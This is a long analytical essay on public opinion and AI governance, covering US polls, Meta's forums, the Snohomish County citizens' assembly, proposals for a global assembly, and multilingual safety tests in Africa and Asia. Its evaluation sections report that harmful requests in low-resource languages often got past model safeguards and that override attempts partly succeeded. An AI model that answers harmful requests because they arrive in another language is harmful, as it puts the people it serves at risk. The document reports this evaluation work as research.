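Some of these pollsters also campaign on AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which opposes the race to superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. But general-purpose pollsters such as Quinnipiac also found large majorities for caution, so the sponsors' views can't explain much of the result. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. The 63 percent figure is hard to interpret if one question covered both, because some people object to a data centre near their home but have no strong view on AI research.

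### How firm these opinions are

Most respondents have never had to weigh safety against something else they want. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69 percent agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them held both views (81 + 69 − 100 = 50). The poll does not show what they would give up if the two goals conflicted.

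Public support for AI rules seems to weaken, but not collapse, when people hear arguments against them. When America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, 19 percent did. After it raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI, 33 percent did, while half still preferred limits. The University of Maryland (2025) tested the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents found it somewhat persuasive, but majorities in both parties then supported all five domestic AI regulations the survey described.

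Few people decide their vote on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. But AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned by a new group that had reason to hope for a higher ranking, since its founder, Alex Bores, is a politician who campaigned for AI regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners could make AI a bigger political issue by talking about everyday harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Data centres may already be having that effect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent of people said they would oppose one in their community, up from 65 percent in March.

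Politicians can therefore ignore a large majority with little political risk, as long as the majority cares more about other issues. This may help explain why no federal law requires independent standards despite 86 percent support for them.

### Why polls don't yield a risk tolerance

These questions don't measure how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept. Austin quotes the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI, and replies that the vast majority of people would refuse that trade. The polls don't establish that they would, because someone who supports safety standards would give Quinnipiac the same answer whether they would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 or reject one of 1 in a million.

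Pollsters could ask people directly what chance of disaster they would tolerate, but the answers would depend on the options offered. If the lowest option were "less than 1 percent", a person who would tolerate a 1-in-200 chance would give the same answer as a person who would tolerate only one in a billion. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues more generally that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

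The public's view of who should decide also depends on the alternatives. Gold's respondents preferred the public to billionaires. The Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies, which came fourth. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans wanted public debates about AI policy to focus 57 percent on science and 42 percent on the public's values. People who want experts involved may still want a say in the experts' goals, and a split this close to even is hard to reconcile with excluding either group.

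### Asking people outside the United States

All of the polls above are American, and Americans have more influence over frontier developers than anyone else does. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, runs a series called Global Dialogues to reach a wider public. In each round, roughly a thousand people in dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and respond to each other's views. Repeated rounds make it possible to track how opinions change. But a thousand people spread evenly over 50 countries would be 20 per country, with a margin of error of about 22 points for each. The rounds can show that a hope or fear is common across continents, but their samples are too small to measure opinion reliably in a single country such as Bangladesh, and they exclude people without internet access.

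Anthropic reached far more people with an AI interviewer, which questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a single week. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore treats the project as proof that companies could consult the world quickly. It removed the language barrier that OpenAI's survey had, but it sampled only Claude users. It left out people who can't afford Claude, people who refuse to use it, and people affected without their choice by an employer's or a government's use of AI. The interviews covered how people used AI and what they hoped it would do for them, which is useful for designing a product but is little evidence of how much danger they would accept.

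### Meta's deliberative forums

Meta has paid for more public discussion than any other AI developer. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Landemore reports that two more forums, held in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI and each had more than 1,000 participants from rich countries and the global South. Participants discussed how open a chatbot should be with its users, how it should handle cultural differences, and how long a company should keep people's data.

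The forums show that thousands of strangers in different time zones can deliberate together, which many people doubted. They also included participants from poorer countries from the start. But the subjects all concerned product design, like those in OpenAI's survey, and Meta could ignore the results. Landemore admires the forums but describes them as "one-off pilots measuring sentiment". She wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution.

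The main advantage of this method is that it compares people's opinions before and after they read a briefing, but the comparison doesn't show why opinions changed. If people become more relaxed about a chatbot remembering their conversations, they may have learned something, or the briefing may have been slanted. An outsider can judge only by reading the materials and knowing who approved them. Access to this information matters more when the sponsor sells the product under discussion.

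### Twenty-nine residents of Snohomish County

A citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, was convened to advise the county council on how local government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* announced that 40 residents would begin work on the weekend of 2 May 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* and KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) both report 29 participants. If 11 people dropped out, the assembly may have lost some of the balance its organisers wanted.

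The organisers wrote to thousands of residents and, from those who replied, chose a group that resembled the county's population. Members included a teacher, a social worker, a retired engineer and a trainee police officer. Each received $500 and an offer of childcare. Over three weekends and about 40 hours, they heard from academics and AI executives, studied a list of AI tools the county was already using, acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim arguing with an automated emergency line, and wrote proposals.

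Several members were annoyed to learn how much the county had already decided, such as using a tool that helps emergency operators work out what to ask callers. One member, Hillary Moralez, complained to KNKX that officials had made many of these decisions without asking residents.

The assembly passed 35 proposals, each with at least 80 percent support. It asked the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, leave final decisions to humans, and create an oversight board of experts, residents and staff. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 23 of 29 votes, or 79 percent, and failed by one vote. The final report also listed several dozen proposals that had won between 50 and 80 percent, which gives councillors more information than a list of only those that passed.

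One argument was about risk tolerance, though nobody called it that. A group proposed that the county stop using any system whose error rate exceeded 15 percent in an audit. Others thought this far too lenient and preferred a limit closer to 5 percent. People with no technical training were able to debate a numerical limit on harm because they understood what an error would mean for someone calling an ambulance. A limit on the chance of an engineered pandemic would be harder to picture, but facilitators could take the same approach, working through what would happen to particular people.

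Some members changed their minds. Moralez had arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all but came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI daily, said he had started to think about fairness and other social effects. Their views moved closer together, as supporters of assemblies hope, but the evidence is two people's recollections rather than a measured shift in opinion.

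The council promised to take the recommendations seriously and to consider making them law, but it didn't promise to adopt any or to explain refusals. Judged by the five questions, Snohomish did well on who took part and gave members a real say over what went to the council. Its weakness was timing, since the county had bought many of the tools before consulting them. It also dealt with deployment risk, over which a county has some control, whereas a county has no control over what a frontier developer releases.

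### A world assembly on the pace of AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for governing AI through randomly selected citizens. In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman both said that developers should slow down, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called for a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) uses game theory to argue that such an assembly should decide the pace of frontier AI, which countries can't agree on.

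Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

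An example with invented payoffs shows why the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two developers, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 4p from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if p is above 0.75. Trust is then the obstacle, and raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 changes the best choice from racing to slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival that slows down would be worth more than 4, and greater trust would make racing more tempting. Even in a stag hunt, trust is harder with more players. With five developers, each has to rely on four others. If each of those four were independently 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four would do so would be about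 66 percent (0.9⁴), which is below the threshold.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators such as METR's could supply some of the verification, but the companies invite these evaluators and write the thresholds the evaluators use, which will not reassure a rival government. An assembly drawn from many countries would have no commercial stake and would not belong to either side in the contest between the United States and China.

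The argument depends on whether the people in charge see a shared slowdown as the best outcome. Some American officials evidently don't. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI [super intelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning". For someone who thinks that way, a trustworthy sign that China was slowing down would be a reason to go faster. It would also be difficult to keep the assembly independent of governments. A public lottery in China would probably need the state's permission, and American officials might not trust members selected that way. The assembly is more convincing as a way to find out what pace people want than as a way to get rivals to trust each other.

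### Landemore's quicker plan

A month earlier, Landemore had worried that a global in-person assembly might take too long and proposed starting with something faster. Her August plan has three tiers.

1. AI models would interview very large numbers of people about what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft constitution, with regional differences left visible.
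2. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators, and could replace any part of it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or throw out the earlier texts.

OpenAI, Google and Meta would run the first tier, because each reaches around a billion people a month and no government or international body can do the same. This makes the plan quick but sacrifices the independence that the September proposal requires. Landemore accepts that the early draft would have limited legitimacy, but answers that men wrote the first democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the corrections took more than a century in some countries and AI companies may make irreversible decisions much sooner.

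The models would also introduce bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. If such a model summarised the wishes of a devout village in northern Nigeria, the summary might leave out exactly the parts that differed from the model's own leanings. Using several models would help expose disagreements, but a few companies would control them all. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise the related shortcut of replacing citizens with AI simulations of them.

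### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation part of international talks on AI, including the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under its proposal, communities would hold their own assemblies, and a global process would bring their conclusions to diplomats. The charity Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Aapti Institute and Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, Ugandan Women in AI, and Ciudadanía Inteligente in Latin America.

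The campaign launched a white paper around the UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that any community could use to run an assembly. This plan is slower and more modest than Landemore's, but a group in Kampala could start without waiting for a technology company or the Security Council. However, local groups may ask different questions, which would make their answers hard to combine.

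The campaign may also be able to build on a permanent global assembly. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote that organisers were already setting one up, with climate as its first subject.

### Is deliberation too slow?

Some decisions can't wait for a citizens' assembly. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day. That was too little time to gather a representative group, let alone brief it.

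*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly proposes holding the assembly before an emergency. Members would set limits within which officials could act quickly, and an assembly could later judge whether the officials had acted legitimately. For example, members could decide that a developer must delay a release when its own experts disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Staff would then apply that rule, overnight if necessary.

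Many important decisions leave time for a citizens' assembly. Snohomish's assembly first met on 2 May and was due to present its report on 8 July, 67 days later. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, so an assembly on that scale could fit between two reports if organisers had already recruited its members. A global assembly would take longer because of translation and travel. The blog essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* notes that ten European Citizens' Panels have brought together about 2,000 randomly chosen people from across the EU, and argues that such panels can reconvene quickly. The panels are good evidence that people can deliberate across many languages, but they had EU institutions to organise them.

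Holding an assembly quickly could be worse than holding one late. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a problem for the distant future. Politicians might have quoted its conclusion for decades. An assembly on AI should therefore meet again at fixed intervals.

### Who pays, and who sets the agenda

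Paying Snohomish's 29 members $500 each cost $14,500. The members earned about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington State's minimum wage, and the total excludes letters, facilitators, rooms and childcare. Paying a thousand members of a global assembly the same amount would cost $500,000, before the much larger bills for interpreters and travel. The full cost would probably still be small beside what Anthropic plans to spend on evaluation, so it is a poor excuse for a frontier developer, though a serious obstacle for a charity in Kampala or a health ministry in Dhaka. If the companies pay instead, they will be tempted to choose the question the assembly considers.

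Organisers have to choose a subject for an assembly even when they have no product to sell. Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, wanted Snohomish's assembly to spend more time on the environmental effects of data centres. She complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the official subject. The facilitators replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals on their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The county's executive also kept county staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the staff who would have to follow the assembly's rules.

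Framing is harder to get right for catastrophic risk. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that AI safety would not come up by itself in most countries. Organisers could be accused of giving members a fear they did not have if they introduce the topic, but without it the recommendations would not address the subject of most frameworks. They could reduce the problem by publishing every briefing, inviting experts who disagree about the danger, and letting members call witnesses and add topics. Participants from poorer countries might still decide that unreliable medical advice in their own language deserves more attention than engineered pandemics. Organisers should report that as a finding rather than treat it as a misunderstanding of the question.

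### Recommendations without force

Landemore accepts that no court would enforce her global constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades and which many signatories violate daily. She says countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips and computing power. But somebody would have to impose those penalties, and the US government, which has the most control over advanced chips, is also the most openly committed to winning the AI race.

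The influence of a national citizens' assembly depends heavily on the politicians who receive its advice. Ireland's government held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution, and voters approved the change. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a citizens' climate convention's proposals unfiltered, then dropped or weakened many of them. Both bodies could only advise. The Irish recommendation became law because the whole electorate voted on it, and there is no global electorate to vote on a frontier model. The United Nations could convene the assembly Landemore wants, but it can't stop a company in San Francisco from releasing a model. Any commitment to act on the result would have to come from the company or a government that regulates it.

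## Tests and field reports from the global South

People in poorer countries may worry about harms the frameworks leave out, and researchers have started to measure some of these harms. The results support much of the complaint that frameworks miss local risks, but the most capable models also do better in African languages than critics might expect.

### Orembo on why safety rules travel badly

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) makes the complaint most clearly. Liz Orembo works at the research organisation Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She accepts that model risks, such as a model deceiving people or helping them make a weapon, deserve serious attention. But she thinks many of the harms Africans experience are deployment risks, which come from the way a system interacts with the institutions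 that use it and the society around it. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in another country because its surroundings there are different.

Orembo also argues that transparency reports and voluntary commitments depend on institutions that many countries lack: working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and journalists and campaigners strong enough to expose failures. These institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". Suppose a developer discloses that its model makes dangerous errors in Hausa, a language spoken in Nigeria and Niger. Where institutions are strong, a regulator could order hospitals to stop using the model, and an injured patient's lawyer could quote the disclosure in court. If nobody can do either, the hospitals may carry on as before. In terms of the cycle that Fung and colleagues describe, readers have the information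 but cannot put pressure on the developer.

This is a good reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, but it doesn't justify doing without disclosure. A health ministry choosing between two models could use the warning about Hausa even if the local courts were weak. Institutions also vary within the global South, and Orembo notes that Africa's 54 countries differ enormously in their capacity to regulate.

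Her article is an argument rather than a collection of cases. She gives four examples of deployment risk: credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that people can't refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. She supports only the last with evidence, which she takes from a United Nations panel.

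### What the language tests measured

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews early tests that found safeguards worked far worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. In a 2023 study, harmful requests in these languages got past a widely used model's safeguards up to 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in English. A 2024 study found that harmful responses were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to defeat the safeguards.

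More recent results are less dramatic. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 across the other five languages, or 9.3 percent of its answers in those languages. Swahili and Bengali had the highest rate, at 10.7 percent each. The model and prompts differ from those of 2023, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress. Software classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and no native speaker checked the classifications.

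One explanation for the remaining gap is that models learn to refuse mainly in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the signal inside models that accompanies a refusal. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful prompts usually produced less than 10 percent of the signal they produced in English. The models seemed to represent what the prompts meant without connecting that meaning to their safety training. A weak signal doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, so these results help explain failures but don't measure how often they happen.

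*IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in twelve South Asian languages spoken by over 1.2 billion people, and reported that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models failed to flag unsafe content, while others refused harmless requests. The figure may overstate the problem. If a prompt counts as consistent only when all twelve languages agree, a model that gave safe answers 84 percent of the time in each language, independently of the others, would be consistent on about 12 percent of prompts (0.84¹²).

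Other researchers measured accuracy instead of safety. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested how well models check factual claims in English and ten African languages. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested them on statistics about Nigeria in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) used clinical questions in English and Hausa to compare a frontier model with smaller ones that a clinic could run on its own computers.

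| Study | Model | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers | 0% | 9.3% |
| *Safety That Does Not Transfer* | Smaller local models | Harmful clinical answers | 5% | 38% (Hausa) |
| *Safety That Does Not Transfer* | Frontier model | Harmful clinical answers | 0% | 0% (Hausa) |
| *AfrIFact*, two sets of results | GPT-5.2 | Correct verdicts | 83% and 88% | 79% and 83% |
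| *NaijaFacts* | GPT-5.6 | Correct answers | 28% | 27% |
| *NaijaFacts* | Claude Opus 5 | Correct answers | 28% | 24% |

The Nigerian result is the most surprising because the language of the question hardly mattered. With 100 questions per language, a four-point gap could easily be chance. Both models got most of the statistics wrong even in English, so the problem was a lack of information about Nigeria, and better translation would not have helped much. A developer that tested its model in Hausa using questions about American hospitals could miss this problem.

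The size of the gap also depends on the task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which tested older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, found that every model did better in English than its average across 14 African languages. But Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was harder, since a model has to write the language as well as understand it. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* tested clinical tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian, and found a similar decline from high- to low-resource languages.

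In the Hausa study, the frontier model answered fluently and followed clinical guidelines, while some smaller models could not keep to the right language. One often replied to Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. A clinic with a poor internet connection or a small budget may have to use such a model. Frameworks apply to a company's most capable models, so they can leave out a small model that is much more dangerous to a Hausa-speaking patient than the frontier model is.

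### Joint tests by government institutes

Government safety institutes have run their own multilingual tests, with native speakers checking the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Singapore led with partners including Kenya, Japan, Canada and the European Union. Participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's safeguards.

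On average, safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Japanese and Mandarin Chinese also lagged, so the problem isn't confined to poor countries. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Some serious weaknesses don't show up in the averages. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points in one category. At least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to override its safeguards in Swahili, Japanese and Korean.

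In the same exercise, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. *NaijaFacts* and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* also relied on automated judging, so their exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

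Local knowledge can change what counts as harm. Canadian reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that one prompt about breaching copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so copying it there would have been legal.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise that added Hindi to the languages and tested AI agents that use software tools to complete tasks. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note that the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They also examined how the work was divided. Kenyan staff annotated answers in the first exercise and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the second. But the lead institutes ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools,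 and no published record shows Kenya running a model itself. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, so poverty alone does not explain the division of work. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

Adan and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. In four, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design. In five, Africans designed the work but did not control the computers, funds or model access needed for testing. In only three did Africans lead the design and control at least some of the resources. None of the projects that compared models' abilities documented access to a commercial model before its release. By the standard of the five questions, African researchers influenced what some tests measured, but their evidence came too late to affect a release.

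More computing power would not always solve this. One study needed only a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and a team in Barcelona designed and ran the evaluation. Ten African clinicians and researchers were co-authors, credited only for collecting images.

Singapore has tried a more open kind of testing. According to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, over 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for ways in which AI applications might leak private data. Testing applications instead of bare models better reflects the risks of deployment, although so few volunteers can't represent all of Asia.

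### The UN panel and the mistranslated antibiotics

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, supports several of Orembo's claims. It finds that models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages than in English, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local patterns of use. It also finds that recent studies show no narrowing of the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages already have the data and other foundations AI systems need to serve them well. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking places, so a lack of reported harm elsewhere is weak evidence of safety.

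The panel's most striking examples are in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned gonorrhoea into diabetes and smallpox into syphilis. It also turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticide in a statement telling a patient what they had received.

These examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), in which Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues tested Google Translate rather than a frontier model. They used it to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half came from World Health Organization health information and half from discharge notes for patients at a Boston hospital. Native speakers judged each translation, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their work.

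In the discharge notes, 46.6 percent of the translations failed to preserve the meaning, compared with 38.5 percent in the general health information. Some errors reversed an instruction, such as one that changed advice to put no weight on a limb into advice to put weight on it. In Amharic, advice to "wean down" a medicine became advice to cut off breasts.

Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to reveal a wide variety of errors, so the error rate in everyday use is probably lower. They judged the danger of each translation without observing any patients, and recorded no cases of harm. The study is good evidence that a popular tool can make deadly errors, but it doesn't show how often people act on them or whether the newest chatbots make the same ones.

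The researchers tried two simple remedies, but neither solved the problem. They had an AI model simplify the English before translation, and separately tried translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Each method fixed some errors and introduced others. "Antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, apparently because the software had no correct word for it.

### Documented harms and hypothetical ones

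The best-documented harm to people in the United Nations panel's findings involves sexual deepfakes. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated in this way. Even a tenth of that number would be a serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a minority of frameworks cover a related danger, child sexual exploitation.

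Data workers, who label the examples that developers use to train and filter models, also suffer harm that frameworks leave out. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers employed by an outsourcing company, Sama, took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool to detect toxic content. A framework would count such a filter as a safeguard without considering what happened to the people who helped build it. One news investigation can't show how common these conditions are, and the UN panel lists the AI supply chain, including data annotation, among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

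Automated welfare decisions have harmed people too. In 2024, Al Jazeera reported on a system that the Indian state of Telangana used to check eligibility for subsidised food. The system had wrongly recorded a rickshaw driver as a car owner, and his family lost their ration card. The case closely resembles Orembo's welfare example, but the system was not a frontier model. Even a much broader frontier framework would not have protected the family, who needed a working appeal and an official willing to correct the record.

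Orembo's credit-scoring example is hypothetical in her article, as is the UN panel's example of an East African scam that uses AI and mobile payments in local languages. Both are plausible and show what researchers should look for, but neither is evidence of how many people have lost money.

The panel also reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness. The programme worked because an existing care network made sure patients got follow-up treatment. This supports Orembo's view that institutions matter as much as the technology, since the same software would have saved few people's sight without eye doctors to treat them.

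### Following a mistranslation through a framework

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in northern Ethiopia uses a chatbot built on a frontier model to translate discharge notes, and the model makes an error with antibiotics that Google Translate has actually made. The table shows how a typical framework would handle this case.

| Step | What happens to the error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
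| Choose the risks | It drops out, because one poisoned patient is not a catastrophe | Include severe errors in health care, added up across all users |
| Set a risk tolerance | The company sets no limit for it | State the highest acceptable rate of dangerous errors |
| Define thresholds | A bad translator crosses none | Set a minimum standard for medical use in each language |
| Test the model | Testers look for dangerous abilities | Have clinicians who speak the language check common medical sentences |
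| Apply safeguards | Filters let the harmless-looking note through | Warn users, or block medical translation in untested languages |
| Decide on release | The error does not count against release | Publish which languages are ready for medical use |
| Revise after release | The company never hears of it | Collect complaints in the language and check for repeated errors |

The error fails to qualify at the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta's criteria, which limit its framework to risks with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects. A patient's death is irreversible, but it isn't large in scale. Adding up deaths across many hospitals would not make them a severe harm under the definition that OpenAI and California use, which counts only deaths in a single incident.

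Capability thresholds are also badly suited here because they detect dangerous capabilities, and the problem with this model is that it translates poorly. A weaker model would pass more easily, even though its translations would be worse.

The company could add errors in essential services to the risks its framework covers, or cover them in a separate policy with its own limits. This step has to come first because staff rarely test for a harm that nobody has asked them to consider. But listing the harm would achieve nothing unless someone then looked for it.

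Testing would do the most good because it could catch the error before any patient read it. Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotics" into "insecticide" in Tigrinya, so even a short test of common medical terms would have found this. Finding rarer errors takes more sentences. If a model made a dangerous error in 1 sentence in 100, a random sample of 250 sentences would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). A company could not do this for 7,000 languages, but it could start with those it says its model supports and tell hospitals not to rely on the model for the rest.

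**Complaint handling.** The patient may not read English, and the doctor may not read Tigrinya, so neither would notice an error in the note. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that these tools can hide errors, make them harder to trace and shift responsibility. Hospitals would need to keep the original next to each translation and have bilingual staff check a sample of notes, because a complaint form on a company's website would not be enough. The developer would need to test whether a reported error recurs, warn other hospitals and tell the person who complained what it had done.

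### Should frameworks cover only catastrophes?

Meta defends the narrow scope of its framework. It says that starting from a few catastrophic outcomes lets it concentrate on the most urgent, "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". The point about limited attention also applies to mistranslation, although that risk is not theoretical. A team that has to assess how models handle food rations, credit scores and medical language in Tigrinya may have less time to notice that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The remedies also differ. Withholding a model from the whole world makes sense if it could cause a pandemic, but would be an excessive response to bad translation in one language. Regulators of hospitals, banks and welfare offices know more about those services than an AI company does.

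The danger of catastrophe is also real enough to justify specialist staff. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, says science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

One reply is that catastrophes also harm some regions more than others, so even a narrow framework needs evidence from the global South. The panel finds the region disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to resist and recover. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) apply this to cybercrime in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*. They argue that estimates of how much AI helps attackers should consider the criminal groups that run scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and the weaker defences of many nearby countries. A test that assumes the target is a well-protected American bank could seriously underestimate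 the damage elsewhere.

Languages also matter to a narrow framework because, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out, an attacker anywhere can exploit a weakness in one language. The industry has accepted at least part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers multilingual testing for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such tests could reveal that a model answers a dangerous request in Tigrinya after refusing it in English, but they would not detect errors such as confusing antibiotics with insecticide.

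Leaving that error to other policies makes sense only if those policies exist. According to the UN panel, less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A strategy is also much easier to produce than a regulator that can inspect a hospital's software. A sensible compromise would reserve the strictest measures, such as halting development, for catastrophic risks and require a second published policy on deployment harms. The second policy would also cover smaller models, which appear more dangerous for patients, judging by the Hausa results.

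### Disagreements within the global South

Writers who want the global South to have more influence disagree about how that influence should be used. Orembo wants to change what counts as a safety problem, and wants institutions that can produce evidence from African contexts. Ee and Kraprayoon mostly accept the frontier companies' list of dangers and want Southeast Asian experts to help test for them. A developer could satisfy Ee and Kraprayoon by hiring specialists in Cambodian cybercrime without addressing any of the problems Orembo raises.

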